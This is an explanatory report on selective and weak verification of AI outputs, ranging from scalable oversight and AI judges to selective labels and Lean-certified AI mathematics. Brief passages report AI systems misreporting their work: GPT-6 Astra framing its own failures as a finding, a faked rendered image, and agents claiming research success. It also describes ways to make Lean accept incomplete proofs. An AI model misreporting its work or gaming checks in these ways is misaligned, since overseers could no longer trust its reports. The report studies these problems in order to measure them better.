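Human reviewers also check some outputs more thoroughly than others. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this problem as part of research on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. That result suggested that people could detect the model's mistakes by questioning it.

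A simpler explanation, suggested by Recchia and colleagues, is that many participants answered the factual questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. This would improve the combined score even if nobody caught the model in an error on an unfamiliar subject. In the conversation records, participants who answered a factual question correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who got it wrong (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. The pattern did not appear on a second set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, where prior knowledge could not help.

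If reviewers of an AI system work in this way, their approval reflects an independent check only when they are familiar with the subject. The record still shows answers on unfamiliar subjects as approved, even though they did not get that check.

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment in which people tried to check unfamiliar answers. They gave 106 freelance workers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Then they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and estimated again. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research, for which half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

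GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. After their research, the participants were right 74% of the time without GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat in telling the two apart, but usually not enough to expose the error.

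When many participants found no evidence against the AI's answer, they took that as support for it. One explained that nothing they had found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding nothing is a good reason for confidence only if the search would probably have turned up a mistake. Specialists examined GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer.

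The participants in this experiment did examine the answers, but their check was weak, so a record based on their verdicts would include many wrong answers marked as right. The result may not extend to specialists, easier subjects or better procedures. In a longer version of the paper (2025), Recchia and colleagues report another experiment in which some participants first read arguments for both possible answers. These participants did better than the others on the questions that the model got wrong, but not overall.

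### Costly tests for promising results

Scientific findings take a lot of work to check, because a specialist may have to repeat an analysis or run a new experiment. Researchers therefore tend to check only the findings that look most interesting. Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, shows what this selection can leave out. Given a dataset and a goal, it works for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of code and summarises its conclusions in three or four reports.

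Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, highlight seven of its discoveries, each of which a specialist corroborated through independent analysis. Seven confirmed discoveries show that the system can produce sound findings, but they cannot show how often it does so. For that, the paper has a separate audit. The researchers took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative and asked scientists to judge whether each was supported. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages imply these counts:

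| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the scientific literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, or interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Accuracy was 57.9% for interpretive statements, compared with 79.4% overall. The audit included only 19 interpretive statements, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some of the gap may come from the check. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find backing for it in the literature, which is easier to do with a calculation than with an interpretation. Even so, someone who wants to act on a report's conclusions should pay more attention to the interpretive figure, because fewer than a fifth of the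 audited statements were interpretive and the overall figure mostly reflects the other kinds.

One of the seven highlighted discoveries shows the same contrast. It concerns chemical changes in the brains of cooled mice, which another team had already analysed but not yet published. For the 15 substances that changed most, Kosmos's estimates almost exactly matched that team's. Its further claim was that the brain was recycling old building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making more new ones. Mitchener and colleagues say that the data could not settle this because they included the amount of each substance but not the rate at which the brain produced it. That claim was therefore still unchecked after a specialist had reviewed the discovery.

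### Weaker checks for harder tasks

When no program can grade a task, people usually either pay a specialist or ask another AI model to grade it. If they use tests for easy tasks and an AI judge for hard ones, the record combines checks of unequal strength. Medical researchers call this differential verification.

An AI judge can agree with experts fairly well on average. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cites OpenAI's results for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, where the automatic grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But the Center argues that AI judges share the limitations of the AI systems they grade. For example, GPT-5.5 produced a rendered image that turned out to be fake. A judge had to open the 3D project and inspect its geometry to discover this,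 and current AI models are still poor at operating such software. AI judges may therefore disagree with experts more than the average suggests on the outputs that take the most skill to inspect.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded AI models' work by hand instead. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and study design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had one attempt, no human help and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Epoch marked the results against the standards it applies to its staff.

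The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the models could do 65% of the work, because the standards they met may have been the easier ones and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of its runs could not return one. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader had to understand the experiment to recognise the mistake.

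Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that again none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A top benchmark score therefore did not mean that a model could do this work acceptably.

Epoch's exercise included checks that most benchmark records lack, but only for a few tasks at one organisation. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing a task that a model usually does well lowers its average, whereas leaving out tasks that are hard to grade can raise it.

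The shortage of good checks may be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### AI models that grade their own kind

An AI judge that grades its own output or that of a similar model introduces a problem related to incorporation bias, in which the thing being tested takes part in its own check. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable models were no less likely to favour their own output, and that greater capability could even increase the bias.

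A preference for AI output can also be correct. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared reviews of unpublished research papers by AI models and by well-paid human experts. An AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews in a large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors who did not know who had written them. Bias could have produced the AI judge's verdict, but the editors' agreement makes that much less likely. However, the editors were also judging the quality of the reviews and may have missed errors that only a specialist in the subject would notice.

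AI graders may also miss particular kinds of fault. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents examined the flagged tasks separately from the engineers, with a researcher making the final decision. One fault they looked for was overly lenient tests, which let wrong answers be recorded as successes. The agent process identified this as the problem in 4.1% of all tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers.

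### Failures that nobody reports

Even a careful check does not affect the public record if nobody publishes the result. Suppose a company runs its system on 50 unsolved problems, finds by expert review that it has solved five, and announces those five. The announced record is five correct out of five, although the system succeeded on only 10% of its attempts. Only the company knows about the 45 failures. Users can unintentionally produce the same effect by sharing impressive answers and discarding poor ones. It is difficult to measure how common this is because outsiders cannot count unreported failures.

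The risk is greater when an agent writes the account of its own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The evaluators could measure the agents against the published technique, but on a research question with no known answer they would have had much less evidence to challenge a claim of success.

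## When can the accuracy of unchecked outputs be worked out from the checked ones?

The accuracy of unchecked outputs can be estimated from the checked ones if checks are missing at random, as the Begg–Greenes correction assumes, and every kind of output had some chance of being checked.

The missing at random condition can hold even when people don't choose at random which outputs to check. A company could check every legal answer and one in twenty cooking answers and still meet the condition, as long as it recorded each answer's subject and, within each subject, its choice of what to check was unrelated to whether the answers were right.

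In symbols, let Y be 1 if an output is correct and 0 if it is not, let D be 1 if people checked it and 0 if they did not, and let X stand for its recorded features. The conditions are:

**P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)**

**P(D = 1 | X) > 0 for every X that occurs**

In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) use "overlap" for the requirement that every kind of output have some chance of being checked. They describe data as missing not at random when the choice of what to check also depends on an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome. Anyone with a complete record can test for overlap by counting the checks of each kind of output, but can't test in the same way whether checks are missing at random, because that would require the results of the missing checks.

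### Inverse probability weighting

If people check one in three outputs of a given kind, each checked output can stand for three, itself and two unchecked ones. Inverse probability weighting applies this idea to every kind of output by counting each checked output 1/p times, where p is the chance that people check an output with its features.

The weights work for the following reason. Among outputs with features X, people check a share p(X). If correctness has nothing to do with that choice, the share of outputs that are both checked and correct is p(X) times the accuracy of that kind of output. Dividing by p(X) leaves the accuracy, and averaging over all the outputs gives:

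**true accuracy = average over all outputs of (D × Y ÷ p(X))**

Each output that people found correct counts as 1/p(X) in this average, and wrong or unchecked outputs count as zero. The method works only if checks are missing at random and p(X) is above zero. The Begg–Greenes correction uses the same reasoning, with the test result as the only recorded feature.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, people checked all 600 of the easy ones, so each of those counts once. Experts checked a random 100 of the next 300, so each checked answer counts three times. The 85 they found correct count as 255, which is the true number of correct answers among the 300. The exact match is partly luck, since a different random sample would have given a slightly different count. The 95% margin of error is about 17 answers either way, or 1.7 percentage points of the system's overall accuracy.

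The weights give the wrong result if the experts were more likely to check easier cases and nobody recorded which cases were easy. Suppose 200 of the 300 answers are routine, with 190 correct, and 100 are difficult, with 65 correct. The experts check 80 routine answers and find 76 correct, and check 20 difficult ones and find 13 correct. In total, 89 of the 100 checked answers are correct, and counting each one three times gives an estimate of 267 correct answers, when the true number is 255. If difficulty is recorded, each checked routine answer counts 2.5 times and each checked difficult one counts five times, which gives the right total of 190 + 65 = 255.

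### When the chance of a check is zero

Nobody can check the last 100 answers in the example, so for them p is zero and 1/p is undefined. A program may not report an error, because it computes weights only for checked answers, and these 100 are all unchecked. The checked answers have a total weight of 900, of which 843 is for correct answers. Dividing 843 by 900 gives 93.7%, the accuracy of the checkable answers. Dividing 843 by all 1,000 answers treats the 100 uncheckable ones as wrong and gives 84.3%. The true accuracy across all 1,000 is 89.3%.

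A very small chance of being checked is only slightly better than none. If experts found a way to check one of the 100 answers, chosen at random, that answer would count 100 times, and the estimate would differ by ten percentage points depending on whether it was right or wrong.

The same problem can arise among answers that experts are able to check. Suppose they check only 100 routine answers and find 95 correct. If nobody recorded difficulty, counting each checked answer three times to represent all 300 answers gives 285 correct, which is 30 too many. If somebody did record it, weighting the checked answers gives an estimate of 190 correct among the 200 routine ones. The record also shows that nobody checked the 100 difficult answers, so there is no estimate for them.

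### Bounds without assumptions

When the conditions fail, a record can still limit what the true accuracy could be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which starts from the fact that the accuracy of the unchecked outputs must lie somewhere between 0% and 100%. Putting those two extremes into the accuracy identity gives:

**lowest possible accuracy = coverage × accuracy of the checked**

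**highest possible accuracy = coverage × accuracy of the checked + (1 − coverage)**

In the example, people checked 700 of the 1,000 answers and found 673 correct. The system's accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 67.3%, if the other 300 were all wrong, to 97.3%, if they were all right. The range is 30 points wide because 30% of the answers went unchecked.

Weighting narrows the range by supplying an estimate for the 200 unchecked answers in the expert group. The system then has an estimated 843 correct answers, plus however many of the 100 answers that nobody can check are correct. Its accuracy therefore lies between 84.3% and 94.3%, apart from chance error in the experts' sample. The remaining ten-point range comes entirely from those 100 answers, whose own accuracy could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

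Unlike the range from 67.3% to 97.3%, the narrower range depends on the assumption behind the weights. If the experts had checked only routine answers and nobody had recorded difficulty, the weighted range would run from 87.3% to 97.3%. The true accuracy would fall below that range if fewer than 30 of the uncheckable answers were correct.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, make the same point about loans. A lender can always assume that an unseen applicant's chance of repaying lies between 0 and 1, but needs further knowledge to narrow that interval. For example, if the lender assumes that the link between applicants' features and repayment shifts only a limited amount when it changes its model, loans from earlier periods help to narrow the interval.

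Someone might assume that uncheckable AI answers are right no more often than those that need an expert to check. At most 85 of the 100 uncheckable answers would then be correct, and the upper limit would fall from 94.3% to 92.8%. Raising the lower limit is harder, because it requires a reason to believe that the system gets at least some share of the uncheckable answers right.

### Sensitivity analysis

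People often need to know whether a system is good enough for some purpose, which may not require knowing its exact accuracy. Sensitivity analysis shows how inaccurate the unchecked outputs would have to be to change a decision.

Suppose a buyer wants at least 85% of a system's answers to be correct. The weighted record already implies 84.3%, so the system meets the standard if 7 of the 100 uncheckable answers are right. If the buyer wants 90%, 57 of them must be right. If the buyer wants 95%, the system fails even if all 100 are right. The buyer can therefore reject the system at the 95% standard without knowing anything about the uncheckable answers, and can accept it at the 85% standard on a fairly weak assumption. At 90%, the decision turns on whether the system gets more than half of the uncheckable answers right, and the record has no evidence about that. (In the example it gets exactly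 half of them right, and fails.)

The same method can test the assumption that checks are missing at random. Suppose the experts chose easier cases, so that the 200 answers they skipped are correct 75% of the time instead of 85%, which means 20 fewer correct answers. For the system to reach 85% overall, 27 of the uncheckable answers must then be right instead of 7. A buyer who finds both figures plausible doesn't need to know how the experts chose which answers to check.

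### Bail and the selective labels problem

Researchers who compare algorithms with human decision-makers often lack outcomes for a similar reason. A judge who sets bail decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether the defendant will return to court. Researchers can later check that prediction if the judge releases the defendant, but not if the judge keeps the defendant in jail. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where "labels" are the outcomes needed to score predictions.

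The missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a machine-learning system could improve on its loan officers. The company could check whether the system was right to be stricter than the officers, because it had repayment records for loans that they had approved and the system would have refused. It could not check whether the system was right to be more generous, because the loans that the officers had refused were never made.

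A system that learns only from visible outcomes can become increasingly confident in a mistake. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a simple model of two groups of applicants, in which raising the estimated chance of repayment for one group lowers it for the other. Everyone in both groups would repay, but the lender accepts only the smaller group, a tenth of the applicants, and sees all of them repay. Retraining on those results raises the estimate for the accepted group to its maximum and so lowers the estimate for the other nine-tenths to its minimum. Because the lender keeps refusing the larger group, it never sees that they would have repaid.

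Weighting could correct for selective labels if the judge's decision depended only on recorded facts, such as the charge and the defendant's age. But judges also see how defendants behave in court and hear things that are never recorded. If this unrecorded information helps predict who will return, the outcomes are missing not at random.

### When the reason for a check goes unrecorded

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) connect this problem with verification bias in medicine. They studied AI models meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a tube into the heart's arteries, but they do this for only a small share of patients. Some forms of the disease show clearly on an ECG,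 but others, such as unstable angina, may leave it normal.

This combination can make a normal ECG look dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have a form of the disease that the ECG does not show. Doctors test 80 of those 100 because of worrying symptoms or blood results, and 45 of the other 900. Of the 125 tested patients, 80 (64%) are ill, compared with 20 (2.3%) of the 875 untested patients. If fewer than 64% of the tested patients with abnormal ECGs are ill, a model given only ECGs and trained only on tested patients will rank normal ECGs as more dangerous than abnormal ones. That ranking will be correct for tested patients but may be badly wrong for untested patients.

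Schubert and colleagues found a pattern like this at an American hospital. They trained three models on patients who had had the invasive test, to predict which of them would then need a stent or bypass surgery. The models had an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers then applied the models to 42,671 patients who had had neither that test nor a stress test, and compared the predictions with who had a serious heart event within 30 days. The AUC was now between 0.381 and 0.478, so the models tended to rate patients who stayed well as higher risk than patients who had an event.

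The two sets of figures measure different outcomes, so the change in patients may not explain all of the drop. Heart events within 30 days can also happen for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. The researchers trained further models on patients in Chongqing, and these give better evidence for the proposed mechanism because each was trained to detect one form of the disease. On the untested American patients, the models for forms that involve a heart attack had AUCs between 0.680 and 0.709, while the model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients the unstable angina model scored lowest, 34.3% had a serious heart event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

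A simulation in the same paper shows why weighting can fail. Doctors in the simulation see the ECG and one other warning sign, and every patient has at least a 5% chance of being tested, so overlap holds. A model trained on the tested patients had an AUC of 0.378 among the untested ones. Schubert and colleagues then weighted each tested patient by (1 − p)/p, the number of untested patients that patient represents. The AUC stayed at 0.378 when they estimated p from the ECG alone, but rose to 0.638 when they used the true p, which also depended on the warning sign. The ECG-based weights made no difference because the model already uses the ECG, and the distortion is among patients with the same ECG, who all get the same weight.

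People's reasons for checking an AI system's answer may go unrecorded. If users check a polished answer only when they know something that contradicts it, polished answers will look less accurate in the record than they are. Weighting the checked answers by subject or length would not correct this, because neither shows what the users knew.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can infer some of the missing outcomes when several people make the same kind of decision. If a court assigns cases at random, every judge receives a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so researchers can see how such defendants behave after release.

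*The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. The researcher removes the 20 of those 90 whom the algorithm rates riskiest, then compares failures among the remaining 70 with failures among the 70 defendants whom a stricter judge released from a similar 100. All the outcomes in this comparison are real, but the researcher assumes that the algorithm would also have detained the ten defendants whom the lenient judge kept in jail. Chen and colleagues report that the 2017 paper and a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method to show that algorithms could outperform some judges.

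Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, instead estimate the missing outcomes. They measure how the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, changes from strict judges to lenient ones, then extend that trend to estimate the rate if judges released everyone. In data from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. The results were similar when the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, so the finding does not seem to depend on a long extrapolation.

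Many studies of this kind also assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would release, and some others. Angelova and colleagues point out that for bail this amounts to assuming that all judges are equally good at predicting misconduct. Their method doesn't rely on that assumption, and their results contradict it.

Differences in skill between decision-makers can even help to narrow the range of possible error rates. D'Amour describes a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that combines the results of two groups of decision-makers in a randomised trial. Suppose an AI system would approve loans for everyone in a certain group of applicants. In one arm of the trial, careful officers lend to 50 out of every 100 such applicants, of whom 48 repay and 2 default. In the other arm, generous officers lend to 60 out of every 100, of whom 45 repay and 15 default. From the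 generous officers' results alone, the system could have between 15 and 55 defaults per 100 loans. The careful officers' results show that at least 48 would repay, which lowers the maximum to 52.

The trial also allows an exact comparison of the two groups of officers. The generous officers accept 13 more defaulters and turn away 3 more applicants who would have repaid. Nobody knows how many such applicants either group turns away, but both groups face the same number of them, so the group that lends to 3 fewer must turn away 3 more.

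### Reviewers in place of judges

A reviewer who checks a larger share of AI outputs is the counterpart of a lenient judge. Suppose a company randomly divides a very large number of answers among three reviewers, who each check a different share of what they receive.

| Reviewer | Answers checked per 1,000 | Found correct | Accuracy of the checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| B | 700 | 644 | 92% |
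| C | 900 | 792 | 88% |

Accuracy falls by four percentage points for every additional 200 answers checked. If the trend continued, a reviewer who checked all 1,000 would find 86% correct. Even if it didn't, C's results put the accuracy of all 1,000 answers between 79.2% and 89.2%. A's and B's records are therefore certainly too favourable, and C's probably is too. The trend could not have been found from a single reviewer's record.

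Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, a factor that changes who gets checked but has no other link to the outcome. With two reviewers, their formula for overall accuracy becomes:

**accuracy = extra correct answers found by the more thorough reviewer ÷ extra answers checked**

Comparing A with B gives 164 out of 200, or 82%. Comparing B with C gives 148 out of 200, or 74%. The formula is exact only if the answers that one reviewer checks and another skips are, on average, as likely to be correct as answers in general. The two estimates differ, so this condition fails for at least one of the comparisons. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many uses, and derive bounds for cases where it fails.

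The method also requires that answers be assigned to reviewers at random and that reviewers reach the same verdict on the same answer. Courts may meet these conditions more easily than companies do. A company that sends chemistry answers to chemists is not assigning them at random, although it could still compare chemists with one another. Whether a defendant missed a court date does not depend on which judge released him, but reviewers of AI work can disagree about what is acceptable. In METR's study of AI-written code, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. If C is a harsher marker than A, the decline in the table may have nothing to do with which answers they checked.

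Adding reviewers does not help with answers that none of them can check. The trend in the table implies that 68 of the last 100 answers are correct. That may be a reasonable guess if C ran out of time, but not if nobody knows how to check that kind of answer.

The same gap exists in bail cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release. If every judge detains such defendants, an algorithm can only predict their outcomes by extrapolating from other defendants. The paper proposes that where experts, such as judges, almost always make the same decision, the algorithm should treat the outcome they predicted as the true one. The method uses weighting for the remaining cases.

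De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. They used the first report about each of 47,305 children. The method made almost no difference to measured performance on the real data, probably because there were few reports that staff were nearly certain to dismiss. In a second test, the researchers altered the data so that confident dismissals were common and always correct. An algorithm that had learned only from investigated cases then did badly on the dismissed ones, and adding the staff's judgments corrected this. The poor performance showed up only when the evaluation included the dismissed cases.

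The researchers set up the second test so that the experts were right, so it shows only that the method works in that case. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may also agree because they share a misconception. Hotline staff have at least seen the outcomes of many similar cases, but specialists who all accept an AI system's answer to a question that nobody can check may have no such experience.

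## What happened when AI-written mathematics was only partly checked?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 42% of the results had computer-checked proofs, and the others received checks of varying strength. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error.

Mathematics has an unusually strong reference standard. Experienced programmers can disagree about whether code is good enough to accept, but a program can settle whether a proof of any length is valid once someone has written it in a language the program can read. The release combines results that have passed this check, one of the strictest available, with results that have not.

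### What a Lean certificate guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A Lean certificate is a proof in this language in which a small checking program, called the kernel, has accepted every step. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that programmers keep the kernel small so that people can audit it. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the author of the proof, whether a person or an AI system.

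A Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, add the desired conclusion as an axiom, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) guard against these tricks in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a tool called Comparator. It accepts a submission only if the theorem proved exactly matches a trusted copy of the statement, with the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.

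### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but it cannot check that the statement matches the question a mathematician asked in ordinary language. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for AI-written proofs that Lean accepts but that do not express the intended mathematics.

Sometimes the conditions of a theorem exclude every case of interest. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about a sequence of random amounts, each of which should average zero given everything known beforehand. An early Lean version also required each amount itself to be known beforehand. But an amount that is already known and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only sequences of zeros. The project's developers later corrected the condition.

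A more subtle mistake concerns the order of "for every" and "there is". Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, give an example from Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely equal spheres can fill space. Inside a ball of radius r, a packing's density can exceed the general limit of π/√18 by at most c/r, where c is a constant. In 2017 a reader noticed that the published version let c differ from one packing to another, whereas the intended statement needs a single c for all packings. (In the same way, "every child has a mother" does not mean that one woman is the mother of every child.)

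The frequency of such mismatches probably varies a lot between projects. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that automatically translated 20 research papers into Lean. Everything compiled without placeholders, and experts judged 473 of the 494 items (95.7%) faithful to the papers. Qiu and colleagues found mismatches in 110 of 197 cases (56%) from 18 Lean projects, but they looked for cases in the projects' records of corrections, so the 56% is not an error rate. They also excluded the repositories of OpenAI and Anthropic, which lacked a traceable development history.

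AI models can do some of this reviewing. The best of the six that Qiu and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% of the 197 cases correctly, while calling every case a mismatch would have scored 56%. However, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, drafted the answer key, and a person decided only the cases that model was unsure about, so the 82.7% may partly measure agreement between related models.

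### The October 2026 release

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) states that OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions to special cases of another 27% (about 100). The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

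Leech and colleagues give 42% as the share with a complete Lean certificate. This most likely means about 156 of the 372 problems, because they give the figure alongside others about those problems, and OpenAI files its Lean documentation by problem. The percentage of manuscripts with certificates may differ, because one entry can contain several manuscripts. The entry for the Unique Games Conjecture, a question about the limits of approximate computation, has at least four under one Lean label, and the label alone does not show which of them Lean has checked.

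OpenAI warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release. On October 7 OpenAI announced that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three were almost certainly uncertified, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step, and if it had accepted a different proof of the same result, OpenAI could have corrected the manuscript without withdrawing the claim.

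Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research at this level. If each was a separate manuscript, people had found faults in 17 of the 722, or 2.4%, within four days. That is a minimum, since specialists could not have read all 722 manuscripts in that time.

Later checking supported one prominent result and qualified another. Someone outside OpenAI repeated the Lean check of a major theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Qiu and colleagues reported in November that the formal version of a manuscript called *HyperbolicObstruction* omits the condition that a certain geometric object be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation. As of the October 10 review, nobody had confirmed in general that the formal statements matched the original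 problems.

### How much of the release could be right?

The bounds from the accuracy identity apply directly if a result counts as correct when its proof is valid. Suppose first that all 156 certified results are faithful to their problems. The accuracy of the release would then be 156 out of 372, or 42%, if every other result were wrong, and at least 369 out of 372, or 99%, if only the withdrawn results were wrong. The second figure is a minimum because the three withdrawn manuscripts concerned at most three problems.

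At least 179 of the 216 uncertified results (83%) would have to be correct for 90% of the release to be correct. A mathematician who trusts the model's written proofs may find that plausible, but the certificates are not evidence for it.

The lower limit also depends on whether the formal statements match the problems. If about 4% of the certified results had unfaithful statements, as in the *Paper2Lean* audit, the lower limit would fall from 42% to about 40%. This is only an illustration, because the 4% rate comes from a different system and from individual items in papers rather than headline theorems. Without any assumption about how many statements match their problems, the lower limit would be zero.

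Some of the certificates may prove only special cases, so they do not establish that the model fully solved 156 problems.

### Which results get certificates

All of the certified proofs are valid, but this is very little evidence about the uncertified ones. A definitive medical test can show that a patient is ill or well, but a Lean certificate exists only when a proof passes, so a list of certificates will never include a failure.

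Suppose a company tries to formalize 200 results, of which 170 are sound and 30 contain a serious error. It obtains certificates for 156 of the sound results and runs out of time on the other 14. All 30 flawed proofs fail. The public sees 156 certificates and no failures, but 30 of the 44 uncertified results, or 68%, are wrong. Because only correct results can be certified, the certificates are not missing at random. To estimate how accurate the uncertified results are, outsiders would need to know how many results the company tried to formalize and why each failed attempt failed.

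Subject matter also affects which results get a certificate. Lean users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that many people have reviewed. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a correct argument can be hard to formalize if it relies on standard results missing from Mathlib, because the author must prove those results again in Lean. In some fields, even stating a problem takes a lot of preparation. Kallel and El Louadi counted the new definitions OpenAI needed for a smaller release in August 2026: three to state a result about colouring networks, and 60 to state its results about arrangements of points on a sphere.

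A related bias appears in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can test. The set leans towards combinatorics and number theory because Epoch AI found the most suitable problems there. Programs can test a proposed network or polynomial more easily than a general argument about abstract objects. One of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew concerned algebraic geometry in eight dimensions, which is much harder to express in Lean than a question about networks.

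Some results may lack certificates only because nobody has finished writing them. OpenAI said in October that it would add more certificates as it obtained them. If later certificates cover the uncertified results at about the same rate in every field, and few attempts to produce them reveal errors, that would be good evidence that the release is mostly sound. If they accumulate only in combinatorics, the accuracy of the results in other fields will remain just as uncertain.

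### Results that depend on other results

The three withdrawals came from one mistake. This is common in mathematics because a new proof usually relies on earlier theorems, and an error in one of those can undermine every result that depends on it.

The release includes an answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof that none can relies on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. If the final argument and the two supporting results each independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. Checking only the 62 pages and finding nothing wrong would raise this to 81%, because the other two results would still be in doubt.

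One model's errors may well be related. If the model tends to get a sign convention wrong, for example, the same error could appear in several manuscripts. The chance that all three results are correct would then be higher than 73%, but a failure would be more likely to affect several results at once. The number of withdrawals would also be less informative, because three manuscripts that share one error are weaker evidence about the model's general reliability than three with separate errors.

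A certificate can stop the risk from spreading, but only if it covers the whole chain of theorems a result depends on. Leech and colleagues report that four other manuscripts cite the theorem about the zeta function but inherit little risk from it because it has a certificate. If a Lean proof assumes an uncertified theorem, however, the kernel confirms only that the conclusion holds if the assumption does.

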